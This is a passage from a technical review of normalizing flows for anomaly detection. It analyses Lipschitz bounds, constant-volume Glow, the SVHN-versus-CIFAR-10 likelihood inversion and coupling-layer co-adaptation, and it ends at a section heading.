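A bound on L2 gives a different guarantee, about inputs far away from everything the model has seen. Its derivation is also elementary and does not come from a paper. Let x0 be the point that F sends to the centre of the latent space, so that F(x0) = 0. The inverse map lengthens distances by a factor of at most L2, so |x − x0| ≤ L2·|F(x)|, and therefore |F(x)| is at least |x − x0|/L2. The latent term is −(d/2) log 2π − |F(x)|²/2, and the volume term is at most d log L1. Adding them gives

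log p(x) ≤ d log L1 − (d/2) log 2π − |x − x0|²/(2·L2²).

Far from x0, then, the likelihood must fall at least as fast as that of a Gaussian with standard deviation L2. Without a bound on L2, the likelihood under an invertible map can fall more slowly. For example, the one-dimensional map that sends x to log(1 + x) and −x to −log(1 + x), for x ≥ 0, pulls distant points towards zero. It sends x = 1,000 to 6.9, which gives that point a log-likelihood of about −32, compared with about −500,000 under a standard Gaussian.

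The guarantee also limits what the flow can model. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves that a Lipschitz map cannot turn a light-tailed distribution such as a Gaussian into a heavy-tailed one, in which extreme values are much more common. If the map stretches distances by at most L2, the size of its output is at most a constant plus L2 times the size of its input, so extreme outputs are about as rare as extreme inputs. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) also proves that if the tails of the base distribution are equally heavy in every direction, a bi-Lipschitz flow cannot make them heavier in some directions than in others. It notes that many flows are Lipschitz by design or because of their activation functions, so their users may face this limit without having chosen it. The limit could matter for data such as financial losses, but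 it matters little for images, whose pixel values are bounded.

We also learn little from the guarantee about unfamiliar images, because pixel values have a fixed range. If they run from 0 to 1, two images of 32 by 32 pixels are at most √3072, or about 55, apart. In the ten-block flow, L2 can be 10^10. If x0 is also within the pixel range, the distance penalty for even the most remote image is then about 10^(−17) nats, which is negligible.

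Much smaller constants do not help enough. The same steps with the inequalities reversed give a lower bound on the likelihood of a familiar image x′:

log p(x′) ≥ −d log L2 − (d/2) log 2π − L1²·|x′ − x0|²/2.

The two bounds guarantee that x scores below x′ only when x is more than L1·L2 times as far from x0 as x′ is, plus a further distance that depends on d. Suppose x0 is a mid-grey image. CIFAR-10 pixels typically differ from the average by about a quarter of the full range. The images farthest from x0 contain only pure black and pure white pixels, which differ from mid-grey by half the range. They are only about twice as far from x0 as a typical photograph, so with L1·L2 = 2.1 the guarantee covers no image. House numbers generally have less contrast than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they are closer to mid-grey.

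### Dense and sparse regions

Vérine and colleagues use total variation distance to measure how much a Lipschitz bound limits a flow's fit to the data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They prove lower bounds on the distance between the data and the best flow with given Lipschitz constants, so training cannot reduce the distance below these bounds.

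The simplest bound uses a cap on the flow's density. A standard Gaussian density is never above (2π)^(−d/2), so the flow's density is never above (L1/√(2π))^d. If the average density of the data in some region is higher than that, the flow must give the region less probability than the data distribution does.

Vérine and colleagues get a sharper result for balls. Let B be a ball of radius R with probability P*(B) under the data distribution. F maps B into a latent ball of radius at most L1·R, which holds the most Gaussian probability when it is centred at the origin. The distance is therefore at least P*(B) minus the Gaussian probability of a centred ball of radius L1·R. That probability is the chi-square distribution function with d degrees of freedom, evaluated at L1²R², which in two dimensions equals 1 − exp(−L1²R²/2). They also give a simpler version that caps the probability at L1·R/√π,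 but it fails in one dimension, where the interval from −1 to 1 holds 68% of a standard Gaussian and the formula gives a maximum of 56%.

For example, let 90% of some two-dimensional data lie in a disc of radius 0.1.

| L1 | Most probability the flow can give the disc | Smallest possible distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.51 |
| 15 | 68% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.04 |
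| 21.5 | 90% | 0 |

With L1 = 5, the flow can expand the disc to a latent disc of radius at most 0.5. That latent disc holds 12% of the Gaussian, so the distance is at least 0.78. The lower bound reaches zero when L1 is about 21.5. Vérine and colleagues point out that if the data have several separate dense balls, the errors on them add up.

L2 has the opposite effect, setting a minimum on the probability the flow gives to a ball around x0, which matters where the data are sparse. The latent ball of radius R/L2 around the centre maps back into the ball of radius R around x0, so the flow must give the ball around x0 at least as much probability as the latent ball has. If two-dimensional data leave a disc of radius 1 around x0 empty, a flow with L2 = 1 still puts at least 39% of its probability there. With L2 = 2 the minimum is 12%, and lowering it to 1% takes an L2 of about 7. This result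 covers only balls around x0, which could lie inside a cluster of data rather than in a gap. Vérine and colleagues argue that a gap is a reasonable place for x0 when the data form several clusters of similar probability.

Dimension changes which constant matters more. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the Gaussian's probability lies at a distance of about 55 from the centre. For a ball of radius 0.1 to hold 90% of the data, L1 must therefore be at least about 563, compared with 21.5 in two dimensions. The bound for sparse balls becomes almost vacuous, because even a latent ball of radius 50 holds less than a trillionth of the probability.

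### Separated clusters

Gaps in the data can still be harmful in high dimensions. Vérine and colleagues compare their result with a 2020 bound by Tanielian and colleagues, which concerns generative adversarial networks and does not depend on dimension. In a simplified version of the argument, two clusters of data are at least D apart and the flow gives each the same probability. The latent regions that map to the clusters must then be at least D/L2 apart. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the probability outside two such regions is smallest when they are half-spaces on opposite sides of the centre. So the flow puts at least 2Φ(D/(2·L2)) − 1 of its probability outside both clusters, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

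For D = 1, that is 38% when L2 = 1, 4% when L2 = 10 and 1% when L2 = 40. Zhang and colleagues attributed inversion to small amounts of misplaced probability, and a bound on L2 makes some misplaced probability unavoidable whenever the data have gaps. Whether it falls on inputs a detector will receive depends on the data and can't be determined from this argument.

Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019), in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, prove a more general limit that depends on the shape of the region the data occupy. A flow is a homeomorphism, meaning that it and its inverse are both continuous, so it preserves the number of separate pieces and holes in a region. A Gaussian covers all of space in a single piece, so no flow can exactly match data that occupy a region with a different number of pieces or holes, such as two separate discs. They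 prove that a sequence of flows can approach such a target only if the larger of L1 and L2 grows without limit.

The proof is by compactness. If a sequence of maps with a fixed bound on both Lipschitz constants came arbitrarily close to the target, a subsequence would converge to a map with the same bound. That map would carry the Gaussian's support onto the data's support without changing its topology, which is impossible because the two have different topologies.

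Le Lan and Dinh used slight Gaussian noise to question the idea of disjoint supports. Such noise would also fill these gaps, but it does not remove this limit. Cornish and colleagues prove that the flow's Lipschitz constants must still be large if it closely fits data that are themselves close to a distribution with the wrong shape.

Cornish and colleagues observed this effect in residual flows of 10 and 100 layers, trained on two-dimensional data with separate pieces. The 10-layer flow visibly spread probability into the gaps between the pieces. The 100-layer flow, whose Lipschitz constants can be much larger, did better. On the tabular dataset POWER, the average test log-likelihood rose from −2.73 with 10 layers to 0.48 with 100.

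### Richer latent distributions

Some remedies change the latent distribution so that the map needs to transform the data less. The simplest is to learn the Gaussian's standard deviation σ, but Vérine and colleagues show that this only replaces L1 with L1/σ and L2 with L2·σ. The flow then fits dense regions better and sparse ones worse, or the reverse. The product L1·L2 stays the same, and so does the permitted variation in the volume term.

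A mixture of several Gaussians goes further, because each component can cover a separate cluster. The bound for sparse balls no longer applies, and narrow components can partly make up for a small L1. In principle this suits a detector well. The determinant bound still holds because it depends only on F. The far-away guarantee also holds for components of standard width, if distance is measured to the nearest point that F maps to a component centre. This guarantee is a small extension of the derivation above, not a published result. In practice, Vérine and colleagues report that there is no known efficient way to choose the number of components, and that methods which train several flows at once, either as a mixture or on separate parts of the data space, have run into training difficulties.

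Cornish and colleagues instead replace the single map with a continuous family of maps. For each latent point, the model randomly draws an index that selects one map, so a point that would land in a gap can go somewhere else. They prove that such a model can exactly match the region the data occupies without any map needing infinite Lipschitz constants. With 10 layers, it scored 1.60 on POWER, better than the ordinary flow with 100 layers. In single runs on CIFAR-10, it scored 3.334 bits per dimension with 5.6 million parameters, compared with 3.422 for an ordinary residual flow with 6.2 million (lower is better).

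However, the model no longer provides the exact likelihood. Like a variational autoencoder, it provides only a lower bound or an estimate from random samples, so a detector that thresholds the likelihood would have to use an approximate score.

### Letting the constants grow

Despite these results, bi-Lipschitz flows can approximate any probability density to any desired accuracy, as Schönlieb and Iske (2026) prove in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows*. The flow starts from a standard Gaussian, and the error is the integral of the absolute difference between the target density and the flow's density, which is twice the total variation distance. The bi-Lipschitz constants may depend on the accuracy, and for data with gaps they must grow as the accuracy improves.

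The proof builds the map from a diffusion process, which gradually shrinks the data towards zero and adds noise until the distribution is nearly a standard Gaussian.

1. They discard the small part of the density outside a large ball and blur the rest with a narrow Gaussian. Both changes can be as slight as the desired accuracy requires.
2. They run the diffusion from this blurred density for a time T. A differential equation moves individual points so that their distribution follows that of the noisy data at every moment. The points move according to the score, which is the gradient of the log-density.
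3. They show that blurring limits how quickly the score can change from place to place. If its Lipschitz constant at time t is at most L(t), the constants of the whole map are at most exp(½∫(1 + L(t)) dt), with the integral running from 0 to T.

The last step shows how large the constants might become. For data within a radius of 1 and a blur of width 0.1, the proof bounds L(t) by 1/0.1² + 1/0.1⁴ = 10,100, and this bound then appears in an exponent. The true constants can be much smaller. In the two-cluster example, one dimension is enough to reduce the misplaced probability to 1% with an L2 of about 40. The theorem does not establish which constants a particular dataset needs, whether a given architecture can represent the map, or whether training would find it.

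The theorem is consistent with the earlier limits because Vérine et al. and Cornish et al. show what a fixed bound excludes, whereas Schönlieb and Iske show that nothing remains excluded if the bound can increase. Their theorem also covers flows that bound only the determinant, such as coupling flows with capped scales, because every bi-Lipschitz map has a bounded determinant.

Schönlieb and Iske also trained 100-block residual flows on four two-dimensional distributions, limiting the Lipschitz constant of each residual branch to L. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target (lower is better) for the flow and for a diffusion model with no such limit.

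| Target | L = 0.1 | L = 0.25 | L = 0.5 | L = 0.75 | L = 0.95 | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians arranged in a ring | 0.570 | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Separate squares | 0.403 | 0.196 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.075 |
| Two crescents | 0.155 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Concentric rings | 0.410 | 0.041 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With tight limits, the flows wrongly joined separate pieces of the squares and the concentric rings. They fitted the crescents best at L = 0.5, so a looser limit isn't always better. The column for L = 0.1 also shows that training can fall far short of the theoretical ceilings. With 100 blocks, L1 could in principle reach about 13,800 and L2 about 37,600, yet these flows fitted all four targets badly.

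### What a close fit to photographs requires

A detector can use the determinant bound only while L1·L2 is about 2.1 or less. Two more calculations, also not from a paper, suggest how far a good model of photographs must be from that range.

The cap on density implies a minimum value for L1. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a score of b bits per dimension means an average log2 density of 8 − b per dimension, and the cap is log2(L1/√(2π)), so L1 must be at least 2^(8−b)·√(2π). The CIFAR-10 Glow scored 3.464, which requires an L1 of at least 58 somewhere in the data space. Lowering the score by one bit per dimension doubles the minimum.

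Variation among the images sets a lower bound on L2. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a function of a standard Gaussian with Lipschitz constant K has a standard deviation of at most K. The average brightness of an image with 3072 pixel values changes by at most 1/√3072 per unit of distance between images, so the brightness of the flow's samples has a standard deviation of at most L2/√3072. If that standard deviation is a tenth of the pixel range, which is modest for photographs, L2 must be at least 5.5.

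Together these give a product of at least 320, which permits the volume term to differ by more than 8 bits per dimension. A flow with a product of 2.1 and the same variation in brightness would have an L1 of at most 0.38 and could score no better than 10.7 bits per dimension, which is worse than the 8 bits needed to store the raw pixels. Using a mixture of Gaussians as the latent distribution would weaken the argument about L2, because the mixture could supply some of the variation in brightness. But with a single standard Gaussian, no flow can both fit photographs as well as Glow does and keep a useful guarantee about its volume term.

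Designers of residual flows have moved towards larger Lipschitz constants. In *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) raised the limit on each weight matrix from 0.90 to 0.98. If each block has three matrices, as in the earlier invertible residual network, the permitted variation per block rises from 2.7 to 5.0 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 score improved from 3.45 to 3.28, but the looser limit accounts for only part of the gain, because they also removed the bias in the log-determinant, changed the activation function and dropped an early downsampling step.

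Larger Lipschitz constants also cause problems unrelated to detection. Liao and He show that keeping the training gradients bounded requires a limit on how much the layers of a flow expand volume, and that this limit becomes tighter for each layer as the flow gets deeper. In their Glow experiments, the log-determinants of the 1×1 convolutions kept growing during training, especially in the earlier layers. Cornish and colleagues note that in residual flows, moving the constant of each branch towards 1 makes the random estimate of the log-determinant noisier, and they construct a simple case where its variance is infinite. Adding layers avoids that problem but takes more computation. Large constants can also make the computed inverse inaccurate.

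These drawbacks give designers a reason to keep some bound, but the bounds they choose are far too loose to guarantee a correct ranking. If a Lipschitz limit of practical size improves detection on images, it must be by changing which solution training finds, and the theorems do not predict whether that change gives house numbers a lower density than photographs.

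## Experiments that fix the volume term

A Lipschitz bound of practical size still lets the volume term vary greatly between images. A flow whose Jacobian determinant is the same at every input removes this variation. Nalisnick and colleagues built such a version of Glow in 2018, after their measurements suggested that the volume term was why images of house numbers received higher likelihoods than photographs.

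### Splitting the likelihood into its two terms

They computed the latent term and the volume term separately for each image, using the Glow they had trained on CIFAR-10. The latent terms were slightly lower for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 images, as a detector would need. But the volume terms were higher for SVHN, by enough to outweigh the latent difference. The trained map therefore stretches space more around SVHN images than around CIFAR-10 images.

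Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, similarly found little difference between CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN images in their distance from the latent centre. Both gathered around the expected distance of about 55.4, so a detector that flags unusual distances had an AUROC of 47.9, about the same as guessing.

Nalisnick and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to suspect the volume term. Maximum likelihood rewards a large determinant, which makes the latent point sensitive to small changes in the pixels, whereas many older training methods penalize that sensitivity. The published Glow code already partly restricts the determinant by passing each scale through a sigmoid, which keeps the scale below one, so the coupling layers can only shrink space. The inversion occurred with this version too.

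### Constant-volume Glow

To remove the effect entirely, Nalisnick and colleagues took the scaling out of the coupling layers. Each layer now only adds a shift:

y_id = x_id,  y_change = x_change + t(x_id).

Constant-volume Glow uses the shift-only coupling layers of NICE, a 2014 predecessor of RealNVP. The log-determinant of these layers is zero. The model keeps Glow's 1×1 convolutions. A convolution with weight matrix U adds H·W·log |det U| to the volume term, where H and W are the height and width of the image at that layer. This amount depends on the weights and not on the image, so the model can still learn an overall scale.

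With a fixed volume term and a standard Gaussian latent, the log-likelihood of an image is a constant minus |z|²/2, where z is its latent point. The model therefore ranks images only by their distance from the latent centre, and SVHN images can get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images only if they map closer to the centre.

With the volume term fixed, SVHN still scored higher than CIFAR-10, including the images used for training. In the ordinary Glow, house numbers had landed slightly farther from the centre of the latent space than photographs, and their advantage came from the volume term. With that term fixed, the same training objective produced a map that moved house numbers closer to the centre. SVHN can therefore score higher without a varying volume term. Splitting the likelihood into its two terms shows which term the advantage comes from in one particular network, but doesn't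 explain why house numbers have it.

### The second-order analysis

Nalisnick and colleagues then tried to predict the inversion from simple statistics of the two datasets. They compared the average log-likelihood of SVHN with that of CIFAR-10 under the same model.

1. Near a point x0, they approximate log p(x) by its value, its slope and its curvature at x0.
2. They average this approximation over each dataset and subtract. The value at x0 cancels, which leaves a slope term, proportional to the difference between the dataset means, and the curvature term ½ Tr[H(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]. H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x0, and each Σ is a covariance matrix.
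3. They assume that both datasets have mean x0, so the slope term disappears.
4. In constant-volume Glow the volume term has no curvature, so H comes from the latent Gaussian alone. They also assume that the covariance matrices are diagonal, meaning that different pixel values are uncorrelated.

The final formula needs only the variance of each colour channel, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values between 0 and 1. These sums are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted advantage of SVHN is

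(1/2σ²) · [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²],

where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian and each α combines the convolution weights for one channel. The three numbers are the differences in variance. Because the weights enter only as squares, the sum cannot be negative whatever values they take. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that every constant-volume Glow would show the inversion, and that replacing the Gaussian with another log-concave density, such as a Laplace or logistic, would not help. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

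The formula also predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN when the model is trained on SVHN, which fits the lack of inversion in that direction. ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, has the highest variance of the datasets examined. As the argument suggests, a Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and especially SVHN, which has the lowest variance.

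A more direct test was to reduce the variance of the images themselves by moving every pixel value towards mid-grey (128), which leaves the content recognisable. This raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

The predicted effect is small, however. Suppose the approximation were exact and CIFAR-10 images lay at an average squared distance of 3,072 from the latent centre, as a well-fitted Gaussian requires. A calculation not in the paper then gives SVHN an advantage of at most about 0.15 bits per dimension, whatever the model's weights. The ordinary Glow had a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension. The formula does not cover that model, because its volume term varies, but differences in pixel variance alone would explain little of a gap that large.

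### Whether the assumptions hold

Treating the two datasets' means as equal is a fair approximation. The average value of each SVHN pixel falls within the range of the CIFAR-10 averages, and the two averages differ by less than 38 on the 256-step scale at every position. The local expansion is less well justified because photographs lie far from the average image, and Nalisnick and colleagues call it crude.

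The assumption that pixels are uncorrelated is a bigger problem, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. Suppose each image in a dataset consists of two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A constant-volume flow can fit a Gaussian with these statistics exactly using a linear map, which gives familiar data an average squared latent distance of 2. The table shows the scores of two unfamiliar datasets with the same mean.

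| Data | Variance | Correlation | Average squared latent distance | Log-likelihood relative to familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Smoother | 1 | 0.99 | 1.15 | +0.43 |
| Less variable but unsmooth | 0.8 | 0 | 8.42 | −3.21 |

The smoother data score higher even though their variance is no lower, while the less variable data score much lower. Correlation, which the formula omits, can therefore matter more than variance.

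The claim that the prediction holds for all parameter settings is also too strong. The derivation treats the shifts in the coupling layers as if they had no curvature, but a neural network computes them and can make them bend. Take the constant-volume map that sends (x1, x2) to (x1, x2 + 3 − 3x1²). It sends (0, 0) to (0, 3), at a squared distance of 9 from the centre, and it leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) where they are, at a squared distance of 1. Data concentrated at (0, 0) have the same mean as data split between the other two points and a smaller variance, yet their log-likelihood is 4 nats lower. The missing curvature term vanishes if the mean image maps to the latent centre, so the prediction may still hold for many trained networks. (Both examples are elementary calculations and do not come from a paper.)

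Osada and colleagues object instead that the analysis implicitly assumes the latent density and the determinant stay the same across datasets, whereas they measured considerable differences. This criticism applies more to ordinary flows than to constant-volume Glow, where the determinant is the same for every image by design and the formula predicts a difference in the latent term.

Their explanation is that flows place simple images (those that compress to few bits) close to the latent centre. They compared five architectures and found this in both fixed-volume and ordinary models. Fixing the volume thus removes only one of the two ways simplicity raises the likelihood. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and its derivation relies partly on experimental observations.

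The image manipulations do not separate the variance explanation from the complexity explanation. Osada and colleagues made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, which also lowers their variance. Nalisnick and colleagues lowered the variance by moving pixels towards grey, which also makes images easier to compress.

### Constant volume as a tool for anomaly detection

Other researchers have used constant-volume flows because such flows make volumes easy to compute. *OneFlow* (Maziarka, Śmieja and colleagues, 2020) looks for the smallest region of data space that contains 95% of the training data and flags everything outside it. The region is the set of inputs that the flow maps into a ball of radius r around the latent centre. If the inverse map multiplies every volume by the same factor w, the region's volume is exactly w·r^d times the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions.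 If the determinant varies, the volume can only be estimated by random sampling, and the accuracy is hard to control.

OneFlow trains the network to shrink this volume instead of maximizing likelihood. In each batch, it estimates the radius r that contains 95% of the latent points, then adjusts the network to reduce log w + d·log r. With batches of 256, only about 8% of the points, those near the boundary, influence the update. On data with two clusters holding 98% and 2% of the points, maximum likelihood training to fit both clusters produced a flow that accepted a few points of the small cluster as normal. OneFlow left the whole small cluster outside its region.

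Maziarka and colleagues tested both training objectives with constant and with varying volume, which helps separate the effect of the architecture from that of the objective. The table gives F1 scores (in percent), which combine the share of flagged items that are real anomalies with the share of anomalies found. The datasets contain thyroid-disease records and computer network traffic.

| Training objective | Volume | Thyroid | Network traffic |
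|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Constant | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Maximum likelihood | Varying | 68.8 | 92.7 |
| Smallest region | Constant | 76.3 | 97.0 |
| Smallest region | Varying | 71.0 | 97.1 |

The new objective improved the score in every pairing. For the likelihood-trained flow, fixing the volume made little difference on the thyroid data and made the score much worse on network traffic. With the new objective, fixing the volume helped on one dataset and made no real difference on the other.

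They also trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the pair on which Glow usually inverts. OneFlow flagged 92.5% of the digits, and a constant-volume flow trained by ordinary maximum likelihood flagged 89.6%, so most of the success did not depend on the new objective. Both used the NICE design, which differs from Glow in more than its volume term, and Kim and Yoon's retrained models had already shown that results on this pair depend on the set-up. These results therefore don't show that constant volume prevented the inversion, especially as constant-volume Glow still inverted on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. More recently, *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) applied flows of this type to the same kind of task, in which a model learns only from normal data.

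### Volume-preserving maps in cascaded diffusion models

Li, Basri and Kluger (2025), in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps*, use constant volume for another purpose, to make the likelihood of a cascaded model easier to compute. A cascaded model generates a small image and then adds detail in stages, so computing the likelihood of the final image normally requires summing over every smaller image that could have led to it. They avoid the sum by splitting the image into coarse and fine parts with a map that preserves volume, so the joint likelihood of the parts equals the likelihood of the image.

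One such map is the Haar wavelet transform, which in its simplest form replaces two neighbouring pixels a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The pixels 3 and 5 become 5.66 and 1.41, from which the originals can be recovered. The determinant is 1 for every input. The other map, the Laplacian pyramid, stores the differences between an image and blurred copies of it. Both maps are fixed in advance, but the diffusion model that learns the density in the new coordinates can change volume without limit, so the restriction did not worsen the fit. The wavelet version reached 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.49 for the variational diffusion model (VDM) on which Li and colleagues based their design.

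They then tested detection with models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC in percent. The results for older models come from earlier papers.

| Model or method | SVHN | Single-colour images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 24 | 0 | 100 |
| PixelCNN++ | 32 | 0 | 100 |
| Earlier typicality test | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| VDM | 53 | 96 | 100 |
| Laplacian pyramid cascade | 71 | 100 | 100 |
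| Wavelet cascade | 74 | 100 | 100 |

Li and colleagues scored the cascades with the two-sided typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues rather than the likelihood itself. This change of score can account for the jump from 0 to 100 on single-colour images, to which Glow assigns far too high a likelihood. It could also account for part of the improvement on SVHN, where the earlier typicality test scored 22 points above Glow.

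VDM is the closest comparison for the cascade itself, and the cascade gains about 20 points over it on SVHN. VDM's 96 on single-colour images suggests that its score was also two-sided, in which case the gain comes from modelling the image in stages. The volume-preserving map cannot produce the gain directly, because it leaves the density of every image unchanged and can only alter which density the network learns. The result also doesn't show that the inversion has gone, since a two-sided score of 74 is possible even if house numbers still have higher likelihoods than photographs, provided that those likelihoods are unusual enough.

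### What a constant determinant cannot represent

*On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Wahl and colleagues, 2024) proves that flows whose learned map itself has a constant determinant, such as constant-volume Glow, cannot approximate every continuous density in Kullback–Leibler divergence, however large the network is. Bounds on the determinant do not cause this limitation if they can loosen as the required accuracy increases.

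In one dimension, a map with a constant slope is a straight line, so a Gaussian latent always gives a Gaussian model. In more dimensions the map can bend, but it must still change all volumes by the same factor J. If the data space is divided into tiny cells of equal volume, the flow can only rearrange these cells in the latent space and rescale them all by J. The best it can do is send the cells with the highest data density to the latent centre and the others outwards in order of decreasing density. The flow cannot remove any mismatch that remains.

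The proof uses a two-dimensional density that equals 0.9 on a square of area 1 and falls to zero outside it. The square holds 90% of the probability. A Gaussian has no flat top, so the model's density must vary across the square. Let A be the region where the model's density exceeds 0.8.

- If A is empty, the model gives the square a probability of at most 0.8, which is 0.1 too low. Pinsker's inequality, by which the divergence is at least twice the square of any such error in probability, then gives a divergence of at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats.
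- If A is not empty, the flow maps it to a disc around the latent centre, where the Gaussian density exceeds 0.8/J. The area of A is the area of this disc divided by J, which is (2π/J)·log(J/(2π·0.8)). This is largest when J = 2π·0.8·e, where it reaches 1/(0.8e) ≈ 0.46. So on at least 54% of the square the model's density is 0.8 or less, and its probability for that part is at least 0.054 too low. The divergence is then at least 0.0058 nats.

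Every constant-determinant flow falls into one of these cases, so none can have a divergence below 0.0058.

That number is a lower bound chosen to make the proof easy, and the true loss is larger. Draxler and colleagues also give a formula for the loss at the best possible fit, which is about 0.31 nats for a nearly flat density in two dimensions. The same formula gives about 3.6 nats for a flat density in 3,072 dimensions, or 0.002 bits per dimension, so flat regions would hardly matter for images.

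Variation in likelihood is probably the more serious problem for images. Under a constant-volume flow with a standard Gaussian latent, the log-likelihoods of the flow's own samples have a standard deviation of only √(3072/2) ≈ 39 nats, or 0.018 bits per dimension. Guth and colleagues found that the estimated probability of photographs varies significantly with their content, which such a flow cannot reproduce if the variation is much wider than this. (The calculations for flat densities and for the spread of log-likelihoods are applications of standard formulas, not published results.)

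A smooth constant-volume flow also has exactly as many density peaks as its latent distribution. In a two-cluster example, Draxler and colleagues found that a trained constant-volume flow left a thin bridge of high density between the clusters and gave both clusters the wrong density. A flow with a varying determinant had neither problem on the same data.

They suggest two repairs, which they leave to future work. A latent distribution with several peaks would allow several clusters, and a learned distribution of the distance from the latent centre would correct the densities, even after training. The second repair's effect on detection would depend on the learned distribution. If the learned density still fell steadily with distance, every image would keep its rank and the AUROC would not change. But if the training images all lay in a thin shell, the learned density could also be low between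 the centre and the shell, and house numbers that land there would then get low densities.

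## Experiments that restrict what each coupling layer can use

Constant-volume Glow still mapped house numbers close to the latent centre, so inversion probably comes from what the layers learn to do, whichever term of the likelihood it appears in. Kirichenko and colleagues examined what individual coupling layers in trained flows do to an image. They found that the layers predict hidden pixels well in almost any structured image, and then redesigned the layers to make this prediction harder.

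### Why a good guess raises the likelihood

A coupling layer changes some of the pixels using a network that reads only the others. Its output for a changed pixel x can be written as k(x − m), where the network computes the scale k and the centre m. (In the earlier notation, k = exp(s) and t = −km.) The layer adds log k to the volume term, so training favours a large k. But a large k moves the output far from zero, and so lowers the latent term, unless m is close to x. A large k therefore increases the likelihood only where the network can predict x accurately from the pixels it reads.

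A small calculation, not taken from a paper, shows how much the accuracy of a coupling layer's guesses matters. Suppose the layer guesses m for a pixel value x, multiplies the error x − m by a scale k, and sends the result straight to the latent space. Apart from a constant, the pixel contributes log k − k²(x − m)²/2 to the log-likelihood. If the guesses are typically off by e, the best scale is 1/e and the average contribution is −log e − 1/2. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical error of 0.1 gives 1.80 nats and an error of 0.01 gives 4.11 nats. The better guess therefore raises the average log-likelihood by 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, for a single colour value.

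A smooth unfamiliar image can gain likelihood in two ways. If the network keeps k at 10 because its training images had errors of 0.1, an image with errors of 0.01 incurs almost none of the latent penalty and gains about half a nat per value. A constant-volume flow also allows this gain, which may be why fixing the volume did not remove the inversion. The larger gain comes when the network raises k wherever the visible pixels look alike. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this in a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST, whose scales were largest for background pixels and for large patches of one colour.

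The standard masks make hidden pixels easy to predict. Under a checkerboard mask, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The channel-wise masks of RealNVP and Glow have a similar effect. In a two-layer RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST, the networks filled in the hidden pixels of both clothing and handwritten digits, although they had never seen digits. The first layers of a larger RealNVP trained on ImageNet also filled in the hidden pixels of celebrity portraits, and the model gave both portraits and house numbers higher likelihoods than ImageNet photographs.

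The latent codes are also local. Kirichenko and colleagues took a RealNVP trained on CelebA, randomly resampled the latent values for a 10 by 10 square in the middle of an image, and ran the flow backwards. The rest of the image came back almost unchanged, and a face appeared in the square even when the image showed a house number.

A 2026 experiment by Kim and Yoon fits this account, although they designed it to test the role of entropy. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN images only and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. The AUROC rose from its usual very low level to nearly 100 once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is less than three steps on the 256-step pixel scale. Noise this small hardly changes how a house number looks, but it makes each pixel harder to predict precisely from its neighbours. The experiment cannot separate the two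 explanations, because noise raises entropy by making pixels less predictable.

### Layers that pass information to each other

To test whether coupling layers could still predict hidden pixels without visible neighbours, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer RealNVP on FashionMNIST with horizontal masks. The first layer changes the bottom half of the image using the top half, the second changes the top using the bottom, and the third changes the bottom again. Most hidden pixels therefore have no visible neighbour.

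The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly and seemed to change it very little. The second layer then reconstructed the top half almost perfectly, even for handwritten digits. A network trained only on clothing cannot have learned to infer the top of a 7 from its bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and that the second layer used this information. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

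A coupling layer can store information about one half of an image in a small change to the other half. Suppose each half is a single digit, with 7 on top and 3 below. The first layer adds a tenth of the top value to the bottom one, giving 3.7. The second layer can then recover the 7 exactly from the decimal part. This works for any pair of digits, so it does not depend on the training data. Real pixels carry added noise, so the encoding cannot be this exact, but an image also has far more values in which to store information.

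The visualizations show co-adaptation only in this small horizontal flow. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that it also happens with the usual masks, where the layers would combine it with predicting pixels from their neighbours.

### Changing the masks

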